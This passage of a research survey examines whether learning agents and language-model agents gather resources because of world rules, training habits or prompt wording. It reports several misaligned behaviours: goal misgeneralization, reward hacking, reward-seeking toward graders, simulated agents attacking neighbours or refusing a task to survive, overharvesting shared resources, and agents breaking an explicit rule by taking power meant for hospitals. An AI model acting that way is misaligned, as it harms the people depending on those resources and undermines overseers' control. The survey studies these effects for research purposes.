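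Ji and colleagues did not test whether agents would gather materials that opened no new actions, but the definition of empowerment suggests they would have no reason to. Suppose an agent holds one piece of wood and has no more within reach. If it can keep the wood or turn it into a sword or a pickaxe, three inventories are possible, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If wood has no use, only one inventory is possible and its empowerment is zero, the same as if it held nothing.

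If there are trees nearby and the agent has time to collect up to three pieces of useless wood, four inventories are possible, or 2 bits, whether it starts with no wood or five pieces. It therefore has a reason to stand near the trees, but no reason to collect wood before starting a skill. It may still collect wood during a skill, because skills that collect different amounts are easy for the classifier to tell apart.

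Stockpiling for later use depends on what a world lets agents do with materials, which favors the structural view. If the researchers removed the recipes from Crafter but left the trees, most of the stockpiling in the first 100 steps should therefore disappear, though some gathering would remain because they measure the inventory.

Scarcity could still matter by forcing agents to move. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for empowerment may stay in a small area where it can switch among many states, and proposes experiments in which limited energy would force it to move on or starve. Crafter had no other learning agents, so the results don't show whether such agents would take materials from each other.

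### Trade where theft is impossible

Agents that can carry goods may also exchange them. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) describe Fruit Market, a world built at DeepMind in which ten agents harvest and eat apples and bananas. Half are apple farmers, who can harvest a ripe apple tree in one step but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The other half are banana farmers, whose harvesting abilities and rewards are reversed.

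An agent can post an offer, such as three apples for two bananas. When two agents within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit instantly. Agents cannot attack each other or take a partner's fruit without giving their own in return.

Agents learned to specialize in what they harvested well and to trade for what they preferred. They settled on trading three apples for three bananas when both kinds of tree were equally common, and three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common.

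This trade developed only because agents carried a reserve. An agent that went 30 steps without eating lost 1 reward per step until it ate. Trained agents almost never incurred this penalty, but when the researchers removed it, trade did not develop. Those agents ate fruit as soon as they picked it and carried less than one piece of each kind on average, so they had little to offer. Apple farmers also spent much of their time slowly harvesting bananas for themselves.

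The supply of trees and the potential gains from trade were the same in both versions, so neither scarcity nor a missing incentive explains the difference. Hunger gave agents a reason to carry spare fruit, as uncertain harvests did in the ten-season example, and this let them discover trade. When the researchers removed the penalty but also stopped agents from harvesting the fruit they weren't good at, trade still developed, but more slowly.

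With the exchange rules fixed and agents unable to rob each other, local scarcity turned some farmers into merchants. The researchers reduced the number of trees in a neutral region of the map. With half the usual number, the region's eight farmers never bought the fruit they specialized in growing. With a tenth, seven of the eight did, mostly to resell it. One apple farmer harvested about 13 apples per episode, bought 63 and sold 69. Its reward was about as high as that of farmers in the version with half the usual trees, but another apple farmer in the same region earned only a sixth as much.

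The learning algorithm mattered too. When the researchers used an older one, only 8 of 16 agents ever did better than an agent that stands still and starves, and trade never developed.

### Trade without protection

The automatic swap builds a kind of property right into the physics. Johanson and colleagues also tried replacing the swap with simpler actions, which let agents drop fruit on the ground or, in another version, give it to the nearest agent. Either way, another agent could keep the fruit and return nothing. Agents almost immediately stopped using these actions. The researchers think the main obstacle was discovery, since an agent that has just dropped fruit does best in the short term by picking it back up and eating it.

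Garbus and Pollack (2023) found in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents can learn to trade under such rules if the world keeps them together long enough. In their Trading Game, fruits grow on the left of the map and greens on the right. Eating both at once earns a reward of 1 per step, and eating only one kind earns 0.1. At night, agents lose up to 10 reward per step unless they stay near a campfire in the middle. Four agents therefore spend every night side by side, usually with only one kind of food each.

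The agents began to trade after about 55,000 rounds of training. Until then, they had only waited for morning. In four of five trials they formed two pairs, and each pair developed the same procedure. The partners stood at least a cell apart, each dropped half a unit of food, and then they swapped places to collect it. Trading on a single cell would have been simpler, but the distance gave each agent time to take its food back if the other didn't reciprocate.

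To test this explanation, Garbus and Pollack took control of one partner and tried to cheat the other, but failed with every pair. This is surprising, because a cheated partner would have lost only 0.5 reward, whereas an exchange was worth about 4.5. The pairs were less careful about outsiders, who took food from seven of the eight pairs.

In the fifth trial, two agents with fruit competed to trade with one that had greens. The agent with greens dropped some to one side and traded with one rival while the other went to collect them. When the researchers prevented this gift, the other rival got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, the idea from anthropology that owners let others take food that isn't worth defending. The world had no attack action, but an agent could still extract food from another by obstructing its trades.

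The night penalty, rather than the amount of food, made trade appear. When the researchers cut the penalty from 10 to 3 and kept the food supply the same, agents stayed out after dark to collect both foods themselves, traded less and earned less in total. With no penalty, some agents dropped food they would never eat, but others rarely gave anything in return. Leftovers had no further use in this world, so agents lost nothing by giving them away, just as the eleventh spare unit is worth nothing over ten seasons.

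Theft was possible in both the Trading Game and the version of Fruit Market with drop actions, but agents traded only in the Trading Game, so theft can't be what prevented trade in Fruit Market. The two worlds differ in the number of agents, the learning algorithm and the food. The Trading Game shows that the possibility of theft can affect how agents trade without stopping them.

### When agents can also fight

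Later versions of Neural MMO allow both trade and combat, whereas agents in Fruit Market could trade but not attack, and those in hide-and-seek could confine each other but had nothing to trade. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which 128 agents in 16 teams tried to survive as long as possible. Agents gathered food and water, trained in skills that let them use better equipment, sold items for gold on a global market, and could attack other teams. Gold and equipment came mainly from defeating computer-controlled characters, so combat was a way to acquire goods as well as to remove rivals.

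Liu and colleagues were surprised to find "human-like trading behaviors" in the distribution of items, but their main text doesn't report how often agents traded or fought. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) keeps the professions and the market but scores agents by the tasks they complete, so agents in the same kind of world can now be given many different goals.

The clearest evidence about fighting comes from the opponents the organizers trained for the competition. General rewards for skills such as attacking and gathering produced agents that the organizers called "reckless", which cooperated poorly. Further training with an additional reward produced "ruthless" agents, and training with penalties instead produced "cowards", which never attacked a stronger rival first. All three types had the same weapons and the same market, so the rules of the world did not determine who would start a fight. However,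 the organizers rewarded each type differently, so the types differed in their objectives as well as their training.

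## Do habits of acquisition carry over to a differently stocked world?

A cleaner comparison than the one in Neural MMO would be to train agents with the same reward in worlds with different supplies, then test them all in the same world. If agents keep gathering a resource that was scarce in training but is plentiful in the test world, the supply in their training world still affects their behavior.

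A few experiments on a broader problem called goal misgeneralization come close to this comparison. An agent's goal misgeneralizes when it stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designer rewarded.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a maze game with keys and chests, based on an idea Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019. When the agent walks onto a key, it adds the key to its inventory. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

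During training, every maze had twice as many chests as keys. For the test, the researchers reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

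Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but they don't report how many surplus keys it collected. They plot its average return, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. However, return is a poor measure of key collecting because the available reward also depends on how many chests the agent can open.

Collecting extra keys need not reduce the return much. With the discount factor of 0.999, a 70-step delay in opening the last chest would reduce that chest's value by only about 7%. Large losses occur mainly when the agent runs out of time or never goes back to the chests.

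### Why scarcity hides the difference

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game with fixed numbers of keys and chests. In both kinds of maze, the agent can open at most three chests:

| Maze | Keys needed to open as many chests as possible | Keys collected by an agent that wants keys for their own sake |
|---|---|---|
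| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 10 |

When keys are scarce, an agent that wants to open chests and an agent that only wants keys will both collect every key. The second agent will also open chests, because there are ten of them in its way and they open when it reaches them with a key. The two goals therefore earn about the same reward, so training does little to favor one over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that wanting keys may even be easier to learn, because the agent collects keys more often than it opens chests.

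Mazes with surplus keys can reveal the difference, but only if training includes enough of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of these mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100%. Under standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, agents kept overvaluing keys until about 10% of the mazes had a surplus.

A theorem in the same paper shows how the habit can persist despite occasional contrary evidence. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of mazes have surplus keys. Getting nothing in those mazes lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could still produce an agent that fails in all of them. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome, which depends on which goals the learner picks up most easily.

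The share of altered levels needed varies between tasks. In a game where a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies on a dish, putting the cheese elsewhere in about 1% of mazes was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that gives better evidence about habits, because differently trained agents play in the same test world for the same rewards. An agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. Shields earn no reward, so they are useful only for protection.

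The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps and another in episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on short episodes rarely saw a world without monsters, where shields are useless. Both agents then played for 200 steps. They had often destroyed all the monsters by step 25, but the agent trained on short episodes went on to collect more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on long ones.

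This result nearly meets the standard set earlier for showing that training determines how an agent behaves, since the two agents have the same rewards and the same best policy in the test. A shorter planning horizon can't explain the extra shields either, because a shield is useless once the monsters are gone, however far ahead the agent looks.

The agent trained in short episodes had only a partial habit. It still ate some apples, and its behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained in episodes of 200. After the monsters had gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, so agents collect some shields just by walking over them.

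Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean something that the agent's behavior is consistent with pursuing. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or want it, so the extra shields are evidence that the agent is disposed to collect shields, but not that it wants them.

### Learning in plenty, then cutting in scarcity

The agents in the last two games learned to gather something useful and kept gathering it when it was no longer useful. Shah and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which an agent learned to harvest when there was plenty and kept harvesting when there was little left.

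This agent earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees appear faster when more trees are standing, and very slowly when none are. The world never restarts, and the agent keeps learning throughout. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Whenever it got better at chopping, it earned more reward, and it couldn't tell from experience that chopping sustainably was any different from chopping as fast as possible.

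The agent then became good enough to cut down nearly everything. At its early peak in reward, it still went after trees when only one to three remained. Most of the 256 copies of the world lost all their trees, and the agent then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing. After that, the worlds usually contained six to nine trees.

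The agent stayed in one world, where its own chopping made the trees scarce, though Thorstad summarizes this as deforestation "in novel environments". The result is therefore weaker evidence that habits carry over between worlds, and one could also describe it as slow learning. It does show that a learned harvesting rate can become out of date when the supply changes, even when the rules stay the same.

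The agent could correct the habit only if trees could grow back. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to regrow once none were left, the agent still cut down the last tree, and further learning could not help. In Harvest, the apples came back whenever the game restarted, so agents could strip the map many times and still learn from it. A habit of overharvesting may be easier to unlearn in a simulation that restarts than in a world that doesn't, such as a real forest.

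### When collecting the means can go on forever

Collecting surplus keys does limited damage partly because the supply runs out. After the agent has collected all ten, it has nothing left to do except open chests. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, instead analyze a world where an agent can keep enjoying a means indefinitely, and find that a small mistake about the value of that means can ruin the outcome.

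Their world has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 and, if it tries to leave, succeeds with a small probability *ε* at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 per step but can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the final state, which is worth a large reward *M* and sends it back to the common state. The best policy is always to try to move, which earns an average per step of

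*ε*(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2*ε*).

For example, if *ε* is 0.01 and *M* is 100, the agent spends about 100 steps in the common state before each trip, and its average reward is 0.97. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives it a reward of 1 in the intermediate state instead of −1, because that state leads to something good. This is only 1% of the reward for the final state, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, while repeating the full trip averages 0.99 per step, so the agent stays. Under the reward the designer should have used, it earns −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world.

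Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. They measure confusion with a reward function that mixes the true reward *r* with the value *V* of being in a state, which includes the rewards expected later:

(1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*

Here *β* is the degree of confusion, and rescaling or shifting the mixture does not change which policy is best. The result holds only in worlds where the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to remain in.

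Such a mixture might arise when a system learns rewards from people's choices. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for their health, and the system may wrongly infer that the person enjoys the taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards makes this mistake when people judge each step partly by what they expect to follow.

The designer's reward for the chest-opening agent was correct, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But an agent that acts as if keys were rewarding should have the same problem wherever keys are easy to get and chests are not. Regrowth gave the harvesters described earlier a reason for restraint, but if keys kept regrowing, this agent might collect them forever and never open a chest.

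Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent had learned its reward function from human feedback. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung, where it could keep collecting reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

### Would broader training prevent the error?

Thorstad doubts that such errors could lead to catastrophic power-seeking, and thinks they become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of environments. A simple agent might come to value keys for their own sake, but a language model trained on text from almost every area of knowledge probably would not. When Thorstad suggested collecting only keys, GPT-4o replied that this would be inefficient because only chests earned points.

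This shows that the model understands the game when someone describes it. Like its refusal to give everyone tumors, it doesn't show what the model would do over hundreds of steps in a world where it had to find out for itself what keys were for. Thorstad more convincingly points out that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the extreme pursuit of power that would threaten humanity. A lone agent with seven spare keys, for example, is harmless.

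The experiments support part of the claim about breadth. Longer episodes ended the habit of collecting shields, and a moderate share of mazes with surplus keys ended the habit of collecting keys. But some kinds of breadth don't help. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 levels. In the keys game, the levels varied in layout, but keys were always scarcer than chests, so the agent couldn't learn what to do with a surplus.

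Varying the right thing slightly may not be enough either. In another of their mazes, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region near the corner, the agent still relied partly on location, until the region was quite large. Training an agent on mazes with slightly different ratios of keys to chests might therefore give a similar result.

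One way to find the relevant variation is to let the training worlds change in response to the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that select worlds where the agent has high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. If an agent hoards keys and leaves chests closed, its regret in that maze is high, so the method selects the maze more often. The most flexible method also generates new mazes by making small edits to existing ones.

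When a separate program calculated the best possible return, the most flexible method prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every positive share of revealing mazes that the researchers tried. Without that program, the method had to use the highest return the agent had achieved in a maze. In the keys game, it did worse than drawing mazes at random. With only three chests to find, the agent rarely got a high return by chance, so the method often underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

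### What broad training might strengthen instead

Broad training may discourage an attachment to keys but encourage a more general habit. *Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, makes a similar argument about reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on the answer. A model can also earn reward by learning what works in each environment, without thinking about reward.

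Suppose training lasts for 10,000 episodes, split evenly among the environments. The model can practice a trick that works in only one environment 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but only 10 times if there are 1,000. In either case, it can practice a strategy that works everywhere for up to 10,000 episodes, provided that what it learns in one environment carries over to others.

In the post's simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, even if it was rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments it took to become common. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do that task, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic".

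Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread during training have been mostly qualitative. Such measurements could help test them, including the post's prediction about varied training.

Extending that prediction from reward-seeking to resource-gathering is an inference, but it has some support. *Physics of RL* notes that much of its discussion could equally describe power-seeking as a means to an end. If resources are useful in almost any world, gathering them also works across environments. But reinforcement learning always favors getting more reward, at least in a model clever enough to work out what earns it, whereas gathering helps only where the resources are useful.

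The effect of varied training should therefore depend on what varies between the worlds, not only on how many there are. If an agent trains in a thousand worlds and resources are scarce and useful in all of them, a habit of gathering everything in sight will do well. But if half the worlds contain useless goods that take time to collect, an agent does better by checking what something is for before gathering it.

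Evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader and another authority called for different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but did not find the effect. Alparslan and colleagues had also found that instrumental reasoning was less common in an Olmo model after reinforcement learning, so the general prediction may hold only for some models or some training tasks.

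### Swapping the supplies

None of these experiments trains separate groups of agents under different supply conditions and then tests every group under every condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest. They trained agents on mazes with too few keys, too many keys, or a mixture, but their main test used only mazes with too many keys and measured return, not how many unnecessary keys the agents collected.

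A full test could use their two kinds of maze. One group of agents would train in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, a second in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, and a third in an equal mix of the two. Every group would get the same reward for opening a chest. Training would continue until each group opened a similar share of the chests it could open, so that no group failed the test just because it was less skilled. The researchers would then turn off learning and test each group in both kinds of maze.

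Researchers could count a key as surplus if the agent picks it up while already holding enough keys for every unopened chest. They would also need to know how many surplus keys an agent picks up just by walking around, as in the game with shields. If agents respond only to current incentives, all three groups should collect about the same number of surplus keys. If habits carry over, the group that trained with too few keys should collect the most. Agents rewarded for control over their inventory, like those in Crafter, would be unsuitable because gathering is close to being part of their objective.

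In the reverse swap, agents trained with plenty of keys might gather too few when keys are scarce. If so, the supply during training affects how much agents gather in general, and the surplus keys collected in the original experiment were one example of this effect.

The researchers should also let some agents resume learning after the swap, to see how long the habit lasts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that further training may not erase what an agent learned first. They trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them on a second goal. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, they still favored features of the first goal, including ones that the second goal lacked.

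Those objects weren't resources, and the mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so nothing discouraged the old preference. Collecting surplus keys, by contrast, wastes time, which should weaken the habit, though perhaps slowly. Brown and Young also found that reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could considerably change an agent's final preferences. Agents that go from scarcity to plenty might therefore end up different from agents that go the other way, even after equal training in each.

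Adding a second agent would show whether the habit affects others. Suppose a maze has ten keys, and each of two agents has three chests that only it can open, so together they need six keys. If one agent collects eight because keys were scarce where it trained, the other can open at most two of its chests.

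## Do language-model agents respond to the world's rules or to its description?

A language model placed in a foraging world is much further from its training than a maze agent that finds extra keys, and the world can only bring out tendencies the model already has. A reinforcement learner discovers that food regrows slowly by running short of it, whereas a language model usually reads this in its prompt. Changing a rule therefore tends to change the prompt too, and the model may respond to the new incentives or only to the new wording. The most informative experiments change only the wording, or change the payoffs and just a few numbers in the prompt.

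### Sugarscape with language models

Masumori and Ikegami based their grid on Sugarscape, a 1996 model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell. Agents in the original compete for resources by following simple fixed rules. Masumori and Ikegami replaced these rules with a language model, and tried eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce. It gains 50 units by walking onto an energy source and dies when its energy runs out. It can also send messages to neighbors, share energy with them or kill them to take their energy. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to survive, but it does mention dying, and at every step it asks for the agent's "thoughts and feelings", which may encourage a model to write as a living creature would.

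When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. Most reproduced soon after they reached 150 units of energy, but some built up much larger reserves first. In a later experiment, agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. Once the population had reached that limit and they had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. More energy was of little use at that point, so the GPT-4.1-mini agents that stopped were following the incentives more closely.

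How the prompt described an agent's surroundings also affected how much it gathered. Agents given the coordinates of nearby objects collected two to three times as much energy as those given a map drawn in text characters. The grid and the food were the same, so part of what looks like a weak drive to gather may be difficulty reading the map.

### Two agents and no food

To study conflict, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran the test with the usual prompt and again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy.

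| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, usual prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
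| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The rules don't explain the differences between models, because all eight faced the same rules. They also give only a modest reason to attack. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps. Killing its neighbor immediately would give it about 20 more, but it would then starve anyway because no food ever arrives.

The added sentence didn't change how much energy an attack would bring, yet GPT-4o went from attacking in most trials to attacking in few. This is the study's best evidence that a model can respond to the description instead of the rules. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it faded when they called the world a game. But the result fits equally well with GPT-4o playing whatever character the prompt implies.

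Some changes of wording did not matter. In preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack". They report similar behavior but give no figures.

The evidence is weak because there were so few trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported standard deviations fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and in one of six with the other. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in three of six trials with both prompts, but a real effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The paper is also inconsistent about Gemini 2.5 Flash, which attacked only with the game prompt according to the text and only without it according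 to the table.

Nor can this test show how aggression changes with scarcity, since it covers only the most extreme case.

### Crossing the poison

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to walk north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, every model complied in all trials except GPT-4o-mini, which complied in 50%. In another version, agents had to cross a poison zone and were told that stepping into it would soon kill them. Compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and to 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in all trials.

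Refusing to cross isn't clear evidence that an agent put survival ahead of its task. The three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 cells on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so they presumably tended to die before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way could refuse because crossing wouldn't complete the task.

The results of the two tests also don't suggest a single survival drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbor in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away while starving, yet it usually refused to cross the poison.

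### Same payoffs, different words

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, ran a more precise test of wording on seven models, including GPT-5.4. In one of their games, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. A player who takes *x* tokens when the group takes *X* in total earns

*x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*).

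The group does best when each player takes 11.5 tokens and earns about 13.2. If each player takes whatever is best for itself given what the others take, each takes 18.4 tokens and earns about 8.5.

The researchers then added a pre-filled choice to the prompt, such as 26 tokens, and varied the sentence that introduced it. One version presented the number as the system's suggestion. Another said that it was "shown by default" and that the player could pick any number. Models became more likely to choose the pre-filled number, but the size of the increase depended strongly on the introductory sentence. It was smallest when the sentence said the player could pick any number. The same model could follow the default under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording mattered more than which model was playing.

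A player could use the default to predict what the others will take, since they may see it too. But a player who expects the other three to take 26 tokens each should take only 7, because the resource is nearly worthless by then and taking 26 would earn a loss. The average pull toward 26 was still positive, so at least some models were following the text against their own interest.

The pull was strongest toward 18, which is close to what a self-interested player would choose anyway, so incentives may have had some influence. The models also had to answer immediately and without explanation, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the GPT models. The models might have relied less on the default if they had had time to work out the payoffs.

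Some prompt changes affect both the wording and the incentives. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that models tended to cooperate in two economic games when prompts covered several rounds and the context was not zero-sum. Cooperation can be worth more when players meet again, so these agents may have been responding to the rules.

### Same words, different supply

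*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which copies of one language model share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and talk about how to use it. Many experiments on shared resources build on GovSim. All but the most powerful models of the time used up the resource, and even the best model preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was key to success, which favors the structural view, since whether agents can talk is a rule of the world.

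Agents may overharvest because they don't foresee the consequences. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that warns each agent that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. The warning doesn't change the fishery's rules and only states something the agents could have calculated. But foresight may not be enough. In a version of the problem with a dominant agent, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that models reasoned accurately about the resource but still often let it collapse because of how the dominant agent behaved.

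*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of regrowth. Four copies of a model run households that together need 11 kilowatt-hours from a shared reserve each round. The reserve starts at 60 kilowatt-hours, half its capacity, where it regrows fastest. Each agent's goal is to keep its own electricity running. The researchers changed only the regrowth rate and kept the prompt the same, apart from the current figures each agent receives.

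The score measures how far the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest, averaged over 24 rounds. A score of 0 means it never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

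The rule determined what happened to the reserve, but it may not have changed what the agents did. If a group always used 11 kilowatt-hours, the reserve would grow in the first world, stay level in the second and run down in the other two. Agents that ignored the regrowth rate would therefore produce much the same pattern.

The timing suggests that the agents held back a little. With the slowest regrowth, a group that always used 11 would empty the reserve in about ten rounds. The actual groups emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, but took 14 to 20 rounds on average. Energy stored in their own batteries may explain some of the delay.

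Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested agents would preserve the reserve in all four worlds if they had a discount factor of 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.90, they would drain it in the two scarce worlds, roughly as much as the models did. The models might have put little weight on later rounds or misjudged how the reserve regrows. Asking for more reasoning reduced Gemini's score from 0.455 to 0.102 with the slowest regrowth, but it didn't help the other two models.

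*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* gives a rough curve of aggression against scarcity. Its agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lose a set amount of food each turn as upkeep. As upkeep rose from 2 to 7 units, attacks fell from 76 and 85 in two runs to 19 in one run. But agents with high upkeep died sooner, so they had less time to attack. Attacks made up about 12% or 13% of all actions at the lowest upkeep and about 9% at the highest, so shorter lives account for most of the decline. With one run at nearly every level, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

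In a further run with low upkeep, agents could reproduce but had to find partners to do so, and there were no attacks. The need for partners may not explain the lack of attacks, because the prompt now mentioned mates and offspring and the grid was smaller than before.

### Changing both at once

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied both supply and wording. Four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid because doing so directly harms people. In the plentiful version, agents start with enough power to survive without taking any. In the scarce version, all four can survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery.

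For two models that often used the grid, the researchers also added moral and emotional instructions to the prompt. The table shows how often agents used the grid, as a share of the turns they were alive.

| Model and prompt | Plenty | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, usual prompt | 37% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, moral prompt | 3% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, usual prompt | 47% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, moral prompt | 5% | 16% |

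Both the power supply and the prompt's wording affected behavior, but the wording had less effect on Qwen when power was scarce. The moral prompt nearly stopped Qwen from using the grid when power was plentiful, but prevented only a third of the uses under scarcity. A safety instruction that works well in a test with plentiful resources might therefore fail once agents run short.

Incentives can't explain how much the agents used the grid when resources were plentiful under the usual prompt. The four Qwen agents used it 19.7 times per run on average, which brought them about 197 units. Together they needed 52 units for the whole run and already had that much. Taking more broke an explicit rule and did nothing for their survival.

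The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid at any level of supply. Mohammadi and Yavari compared the 11 models in pairs under the same supply and found a significant difference in about 84% of the comparisons. Only five of the 11 changed their behavior significantly as supply changed. According to Mohammadi and Yavari, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, *Survival Games*, found that models in conflict with humans over scarce resources were highly sensitive to the prompt.

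In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small models earn energy by answering exam questions and lose it with every word fragment they generate. An agent that runs out stops until another agent donates energy to it. The agents never donated when told to maximize their own energy, but when told to maximize the group's total, one agent used 29% of its actions to donate.

Halving the number of questions had little effect on donations. But when the researchers stopped charging larger models more per word fragment, no agent ran out, and none donated under either goal. Donations therefore depended on both the stated goal and a rule that left some agents unable to act.

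Most donations went to the two largest models, which earned only 0.36 and 0.45 units for every unit they spent, so reviving them probably lowered the group's total. The donors seem to have done what cooperative agents are supposed to do, rather than what the new goal in their prompt gave them reason to do. Competitive agents rarely acted ruthlessly. When Hansen and colleagues let agents cancel the reward for a question at little cost, only one model did so, four times in all.

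### Accumulating past the target

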